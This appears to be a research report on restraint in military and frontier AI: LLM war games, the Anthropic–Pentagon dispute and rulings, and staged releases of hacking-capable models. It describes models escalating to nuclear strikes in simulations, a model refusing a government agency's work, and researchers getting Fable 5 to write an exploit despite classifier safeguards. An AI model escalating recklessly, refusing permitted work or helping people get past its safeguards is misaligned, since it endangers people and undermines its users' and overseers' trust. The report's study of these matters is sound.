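Public opinion is usually discussed as a restraint on nuclear use, and it apparently restrained Nixon in 1969. In the Iranian scenario, it worked in both directions. A third of the officials saw no poll, and their answers generally fell between those of the other two groups, which suggests that public opposition made officials more cautious and public support made them bolder. This is worrying given the earlier finding that almost 60% of Americans would approve of a strike on an Iranian city. An adviser who reads such a poll may conclude that the president could withstand the political backlash from a strike, or that refusing to order one would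 lose the president the next election.

Public opinion had limited influence. When more than 80% of the public was in favour, 43% of American officials and 65% of MPs still did not say they were likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran. When the public was just as strongly opposed, a third of American officials said they were likely to advise one. Real opinion is also seldom so lopsided, and a 60–40 split would probably move advisers less. The participants were also not the people who would make the decision. The officials came from Prolific, an online survey platform, and probably few of them had ever handled nuclear policy. MPs have experience of facing voters, but most will never advise a prime minister on a nuclear strike.

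### Crises played by language models

Governments have long used war games to rehearse decisions that are too dangerous to test in reality. Reid Pauly studied the records of American games from the Cold War and found that the officials and officers who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even though the crises were simulated. Researchers have since run war games with language models as the players.

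Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early version, published in 2024, with five models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of a single model ran eight imaginary countries and chose their diplomatic and military actions over fourteen turns. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. In rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm was the most extreme, which suggests that this training made some difference. These models are now several generations out of date.

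In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. They chose from moves ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, although full-scale attacks on cities were rare. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. No model ever chose to give way, even when losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it had a deadline.

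The models behaved very differently from Pauly's human players, but the two sets of games had different rules, and their design may account for some of the difference. A game that starts in a nuclear crisis and lists nuclear strikes among the available moves encourages players to use them. A model may also respond as if the exercise were fiction, in which nobody dies and a dramatic move is appropriate. But Pauly's players also knew they were in a game, and they still held back.

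The models used nuclear weapons in the games even though they had learned from human writing, which contains a great deal of moral argument against them. That matters if officers start asking such systems for advice. The results are poor evidence about how presidents behave, since a model has no voters, no family in the target area and no memory of Hiroshima. They also can't show how a model would act if connected to real weapons. Payne's deadline result is nevertheless a good reason for caution, because a model that looked restrained in one set of tests became much more aggressive after a small change to the rules. An army could test a system thoroughly and still be surprised by it in a war.

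## Company records: staff protest and refusals over military AI

Armies get their language models, and much of their other AI, from a few companies that also sell to the public. Since 2018, employees of those companies have protested against military work, and executives have refused it or put conditions in the contract. The Pentagon has so far found other suppliers willing to do the work, but in 2026 public pressure seems to have tightened the terms one of them agreed to.

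### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google joined that year as a subcontractor, supplying software that identified vehicles and other objects in the footage. Many of its employees first heard about Google's involvement from a news report in March 2018. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive" uses. Employees who objected thought officers would use the results to decide whom to attack.

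More than 4,000 Google employees, about one in twenty, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that promised much less than the letter had asked for. Google would not design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

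Protest is by far the most likely reason for the withdrawal. Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The contract was initially worth only about $9 million, but leaked emails showed that executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, so withdrawing meant giving up business they wanted.

Maven continued without Google. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, reportedly took over much of the work by 2019, and Amazon and Microsoft also had parts of it. In 2024 Palantir won a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to about $1.3 billion. By 2024 Maven did far more than sort video, and an American official told Bloomberg that it had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. Google's departure may have delayed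 some of this, but no public record shows by how much.

In February 2025 Google deleted its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Two of its executives said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, and because Google had written it alone, the company needed nobody's consent to drop it.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had loosened its own rules a year earlier. Until January 2024 its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. It then removed the general ban on military use but still told customers not to use its models to develop weapons or harm people. That December it announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* records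 that in July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. None of the four was still refusing military work, and the remaining dispute was over the conditions.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was an unlikely company to fall out with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the company had passed an 18-month vetting process to work on top-secret projects. Its terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, and forbade only a few uses, including lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails from both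 sides.

Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits in its usage policy, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

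Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. Better models would weaken the first objection but probably strengthen the second. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

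Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

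Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including non-military work. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026).

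Talks continued anyway. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

American forces also reportedly kept using Claude after the government banned the company that makes it. The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the ban. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that the military used Claude in that war, and in an earlier operation called Absolute Resolve, through the Maven Smart System. Maven is the project that Google abandoned in 2018.

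Some critics thought Anthropic's limits missed the main problem. In the Abolitionist Law Center's *investigating domestic conduct fueling war crimes abroad*, four advocacy groups accuse the United States of using Claude to commit war crimes in Iran. They object to semi-autonomous uses, in which a person still approves each attack. Neither of Anthropic's limits covered such uses.

### What the rivals accepted

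OpenAI said its agreement contained the same two prohibitions and a third, on automated high-stakes decisions, but the wording it published was weaker. The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but could not let them independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. This clause mostly obliges the Pentagon to follow rules it already has, and it can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI added practical safeguards, such as running the models only on cloud servers, where its safety software and cleared staff could monitor them. Amodei called these "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. His opinion deserves somewhat less weight because OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his customer.

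Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and users responded to the deal by organising a boycott of ChatGPT. One market-research firm estimated that Americans deleted the app about four times as often as on the previous day, while Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart. On 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He announced new wording under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

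This is the clearest case of pressure changing the text of a military AI contract. The change came within three days, and Altman linked it to how the deal had looked. Lawyers had also found holes in the first version, so the change can't be credited entirely to the boycott and the staff letter. The word "intentionally" leaves the Pentagon some leeway, and the change did not strengthen the clause on autonomous weapons.

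Other suppliers accepted broader terms from the Pentagon. xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work, according to news reports in February. In April *The Information* reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly added that its AI should not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no right to veto lawful operations. More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to turn down classified work, but the company signed the contract anyway. In 2018 a letter with many more signatures had led Google to end a contract.

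A staff letter also failed at Microsoft in 2019, when employees asked the company to cancel a contract for army headsets. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from democratically elected governments. But in September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after months of staff protest and a report in *The Guardian* that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

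Changed circumstances probably explain some of the difference between Google's two responses. In 2018 the company was competing hard for scarce AI researchers and had only one small military AI contract to lose. By 2026 it had been selling cloud services to the armed forces for years, its main rivals had already signed, and the government had punished the one company that refused.

### Two courts, two answers

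Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the labels in two courts, winning in San Francisco and losing in Washington.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A 2010 law on military purchasing | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2–1 |
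| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Evidence of a security risk | Nothing to suggest Anthropic would sabotage Claude | "Ample support" |

Lin, the judge in San Francisco, had to decide whether the government would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private, and she thought it would not have. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and raised no security concern. One business day after Hegseth's announcement, an official wrote the Pentagon's four-page justification, complaining that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the government had retaliated against speech protected by the First Amendment, had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law meant for saboteurs.

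The government also narrowed its technical argument during the lawsuit. Officials first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not dispute this. Government lawyers argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. At a hearing in July, they said that AI models were too large and opaque to inspect like ordinary hardware, the Associated Press reported. Lin wrote in her order that this was equally true of every other supplier's models.

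The appeals court in Washington had already sided with the government once. On 8 April it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war. (The Congressional Research Service wrote that this undid an earlier order by Lin in Anthropic's favour. It did not, because her order concerned the other law, and the government went on obeying it.)

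In September, a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the ruling, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also reasoned that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured regulating AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

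The judges interpreted some of the same events very differently. One refusal in the record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the government one, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She treated the refusal as a customer-service matter, but a judge worried about a model refusing an order in battle could see it as a warning.

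The courts split partly because the two laws are worded differently, and an American company fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". They also disagreed about motive, but each may be right about a different act. Hegseth had demanded the same clause from every supplier in January, so he would probably have stopped buying from Anthropic even if Amodei had kept quiet, which fits the appeals court's account. But he also told contractors to cut unrelated ties with the company, and Trump extended the ban to agencies with no part in national security. Retaliation explains those orders, which only Lin was reviewing, much better than a dispute over a contract term does.

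Both rulings apply for now. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the appeals court upheld the label that keeps Claude out of military contracts. Lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's words suggest it had other threats in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would take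 the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

Even a final victory for Anthropic might not protect a company's right to limit how customers use its technology. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, points out that Judge Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about such limits count as protected speech. She protected Anthropic's right to criticise the Pentagon, and said the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

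### Whether a supplier may limit lawful operations

The government's main argument is that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote this after the April ruling, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made the case more carefully in a statement from the institute. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

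One episode in the negotiations gives this argument some support. A Pentagon official testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on that call during an attack. Anthropic seems to have meant this as a concession, since the limit would otherwise have had no exceptions, but it would still have given a company a say in a live operation.

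Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The contract stated Anthropic's limits in advance, so the Pentagon knew what it was buying. A manufacturer that warns an air force not to fly an aircraft above a certain speed is not taking command of the air force. That comparison works for autonomous weapons, where Amodei worried about reliability, but less well for surveillance, where he feared that Claude would be too good at it.

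A promise to stay within the law also left the Pentagon free to do much of what Anthropic was worried about. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can waive some of its own rules on them. On surveillance, Amodei's complaint was that the law had fallen behind.

Thayer's argument seems like a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, and Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could. But it is a poor reason to punish the company beyond that. A supplier that risks losing its other customers by refusing does not really have the freedom to decline that Thayer says it should have.

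### What the refusals changed

Nobody has shown that any company's refusal stopped a military use of AI. Maven continued and expanded. In Anthropic's case, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's refusal did not prevent either use, and if it was false, the Pentagon could turn to at least two other suppliers that had reportedly accepted all lawful uses.

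Claude was harder to replace than Google's image software had been. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, and Hegseth probably would not have threatened to force Anthropic to supply something he could easily buy elsewhere. In April, while the government was defending the label in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency was starting to use it. A supplier that is hard to replace has some bargaining power, but Anthropic did not have enough to keep its two limits in a military contract.

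By refusing, Anthropic risked losing far more than the original agreement, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. The company estimated that the government's measures, if the courts let them stand, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times the agreement's annual value. More than a hundred business customers asked whether they could safely keep doing business with it, and one partner switched to a competitor for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's orders prevented most of the damage, and the government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing, but a smaller company might not have survived long enough to win in court.

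Other suppliers have probably noticed the measures. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the measures would discourage experts from openly debating the dangers of AI. When Google withdrew from Maven, it lost one contract and drew angry criticism from former officials. After 2026, an executive considering a similar refusal also has to consider the risk of losing civilian business.

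Company refusals have changed the contract terms for military AI more than they have changed its use. OpenAI's amended clause on surveillance is a gain if the Pentagon honours it, and it would probably not exist if Anthropic had not made the issue public first. Outsiders cannot check whether the Pentagon honours the clause, because the work is classified. Some members of Congress want to settle the matter by law, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon could not escape limits set by law by changing supplier.

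## Release records: which AI capabilities developers withheld and for how long

AI companies can also restrain themselves by deciding who gets to use a new model. A developer can keep the model in-house, give a few partners access, or sell public access with safeguards that block dangerous requests. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable computers can copy and run. A company can reverse any of these decisions except the last. Most of these decisions have public dates, so researchers can measure how long one company's caution kept a capability from everyone else.

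| Capability | Stated danger | First restricted release | General release | First comparable tool elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's face search (disclosed 2011) | Tracking people | None | Never | FindFace in Russia, 2016 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2, full version | Fake news, impersonation, spam | February 2019, smaller version only | November 2019 | A copy with public weights, August 2019 |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine | Impersonation | Late 2023, a few partners | None by March 2025 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 |
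| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Cyberattacks | 7 April 2026, about 50 organisations | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 with safeguards | GPT-5.5, about 23 April 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Cyberattacks | 7 May 2026, vetted defenders | Only GPT-5.5, which has more guardrails | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Cyberattacks | 9 June 2026, vetted organisations | None by December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, with public weights, November 2026 |

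### Faces, text and voices

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that the company had built face recognition and decided to stop, because he worried about combining it with phone tracking. Five years later the Russian service FindFace let anyone photograph a stranger and look for a match on a social network. An American start-up, Clearview AI, sold police a similar tool built on billions of photos copied from the web. In June 2020 Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to American police, but Clearview kept selling it to them. Google's five-year delay is still the longest in the table, probably because few other organisations had the software and the photographs in 2011.

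OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for almost nine months. During that time it released progressively larger versions and worked with universities to study how people might misuse them. Two computer science graduates published their own replica after six months, arguing that anyone with about $50,000 could do the same. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it published a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text. Seven months later it announced GPT-3, a much more powerful model, more than a hundred times larger, that it had been building while it withheld GPT-2.

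In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company withheld the cloning tool but was already using the same technology for ChatGPT's preset voices. Withholding the tool did little to keep voice cloning from the public, since ElevenLabs had by then been selling it for more than a year. That January, a political consultant had used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay at home.

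### Nine weeks with Mythos Preview

The best-documented period of withholding began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the damage could be severe. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so they could repair important software first.

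On 9 June, after 63 days, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) focuses on the company's change of position, since it had recently considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had repeated that view on 22 May, 18 days before the release.

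Outsiders tested the safeguards for more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short trial. But Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in release, decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

The time was also meant for fixing software, with mixed results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May reports that partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and progress there was much slower.

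| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (some unchecked) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

If the unchecked flaws prove real at the same rate as the checked ones, there are nearly 3,900 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched about 2%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough. The software industry normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, which is longer than the time between the restricted and public releases.

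In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic publicity move, complained that almost nothing had been patched and objected to having to take the company's word for the details. The security company VulnCheck later found that Anthropic's public ledger had stood at 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks, and that ten findings had passed their disclosure deadline without appearing. These problems don't prove that the effort failed, since a ledger can lag behind repairs and patches were still arriving, but they make it hard for outsiders to judge how much the interval improved anyone's security.

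Some critics also doubt that there was much to withhold. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports two studies in which small, freely available models reproduced most of the analyses that Anthropic had showcased. But explaining a flaw is only part of an attack, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. That is better evidence of a real difference in capability.

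### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) dates the public release of GPT-5.5 to about 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic, its closest rival, announced Mythos. Security testing suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI must have trained most or all of GPT-5.5 before it knew what Anthropic would do. Anthropic's restraint therefore kept similar capabilities off sale for only about two weeks, though OpenAI also had guardrails and reserved a less guarded version for vetted defenders.

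Models with public weights took longer to catch up, and they matter more because their developers can't monitor users or withdraw the model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It described the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

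In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was well behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Moonshot released a much stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June and still reserves for vetted users. The report concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, but that open models have become better at hacking.

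Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had similar scores in UK hacking tests. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to say which is better. Neither model could break into the hardest network, and nobody was defending any of the networks, so the tests don't show that either model could defeat a well-run security team. But each successful attack with Kimi cost only about $42, and Kimi didn't refuse any requests.

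Defenders had about seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the arrival of a similar model that nobody could withdraw. That was long enough for a large company to repair its own code, but perhaps not for volunteers with several thousand flaws to fix or for the many businesses that are slow to install updates.

### Withholding a model and not building it

Developers had already built every capability in the table, and they can still use an unreleased model to write code and train the next model. Governments can use one too. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the American government and extended the Glasswing project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. "Withheld" in this case meant that the public could not use the model, but organisations employing more than a million people could.

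Refusing to build a dangerous capability is hard in AI because the same general skills can make a model both dangerous and useful. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which customers pay for. A company that refused to build the hacking skill would therefore have had to give up the coding skill too. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest restricted model as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, differing only in its safeguards.

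Moonshot tried to separate programming skill from hacking skill. It said that it had removed hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This is the clearest case in this section of a developer changing the model itself, but AISI then found that the model still matched Mythos 5. The model might have done even better with the data left in, and nobody outside the company can check how much Moonshot removed. Even so, the result suggests that a model that programs well can learn to hack from little hacking data.

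### Polls, a petition and export controls

In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of Americans preferred to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these delayed new capabilities. Neither question specified what respondents would lose, and the experiments on nuclear weapons showed that people who endorse a principle in a poll often abandon it in a scenario where keeping to it requires a sacrifice.

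In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer is known to have cancelled a model because of the statement, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than six months later. An earlier letter, in March 2023, asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Its signatories included Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company the same year.

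On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that provided for a voluntary system of government access to powerful models before their release. Ten days later his administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreigners from using them even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality, so it had to switch both models off for everyone. The government had already punished Anthropic in February for limiting military use of its models.

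A report from Amazon prompted the controls. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, its own and its competitors', and found that all of them could write the same exploit. If that is right, the controls withheld no capability that attackers couldn't get from other models. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also block more harmless programming requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

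Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The government's next known intervention affected research more directly. In December, Martin reports, Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. According to earlier reports, the National Security Agency had been urging AI developers to rein in work of this kind. If the companies comply, some methods of attack may go undiscovered for a while. But Anthropic's announcement restricts customers' use of Claude and leaves the model's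 mathematical ability intact.

The government changed who could use certain models, when, and which requests the safeguards blocked. There is no public evidence that it stopped anyone from training a model. The polls and the petition may have made these measures politically easier, but the official reason for the June controls was security, and the dates fit Amazon's report much better than they fit any change in public opinion.

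### An international halt

If one company stops alone, another will soon catch up, and when there are many developers, at least one is likely to go ahead. Musk has given this as his reason for taking part in the AI race, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They propose a halt led by the United States and China that would eventually cover everyone and could last for decades.

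The agreement would limit the computation developers may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Several well-known models of 2025 already exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory onwards, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored data centre.

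Rough arithmetic shows why 16 chips might be a sensible limit. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, or perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, sixteen of them would do 8 × 10^15 a second and take about four years to reach 10^24 operations. They would reach 10^22 in only about two weeks, so cheating on the lower limit would be easy.

More efficient training methods would gradually undermine both limits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, someone could train its equal below the legal limit in just over four years at the slow rate, or in under 14 months at the fast rate. The proposed agreement would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. Inspectors can count chips, but they would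 have to rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear arms control is the obvious model for such an agreement, and AI differs from it in at least three awkward ways.

The most serious problem is that models can be copied. Every new bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure, but the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and can be copied onto a cheap portable drive. Barnett points out that a government could destroy every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so. Training such a model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a handful can run it. He concludes that governments would have to act before anyone trains it, since controlling small groups of chips worldwide might be too difficult.

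Profitable civilian uses are much harder to separate from dangerous ones in AI than in nuclear technology. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bombs typically need about 90%, so inspectors can tell the two uses apart. They could not make the same distinction between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one model sold under two sets of rules. A treaty that banned the dangerous version would take a profitable product from millions of customers.

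Scher and colleagues admit that no one knows how much training makes a model dangerous, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. They therefore set their training limit low, which makes the agreement safer but much harder to get governments to accept.

Nuclear history is still useful as a warning for an AI freeze. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would hand their most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The plan failed, and one of the scholars Hatz reviews blames the Soviet belief that it would make American dominance permanent. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI freeze could meet similar suspicion from both China and the United States. China might see it as locking in the American lead, while Scher and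 colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks for the United States.

### Proving restraint to a rival

A government might build very powerful AI and promise not to use it to destroy other countries. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make that promise believable. They worry that a rival might otherwise start a war to stop the United States from getting such a system first.

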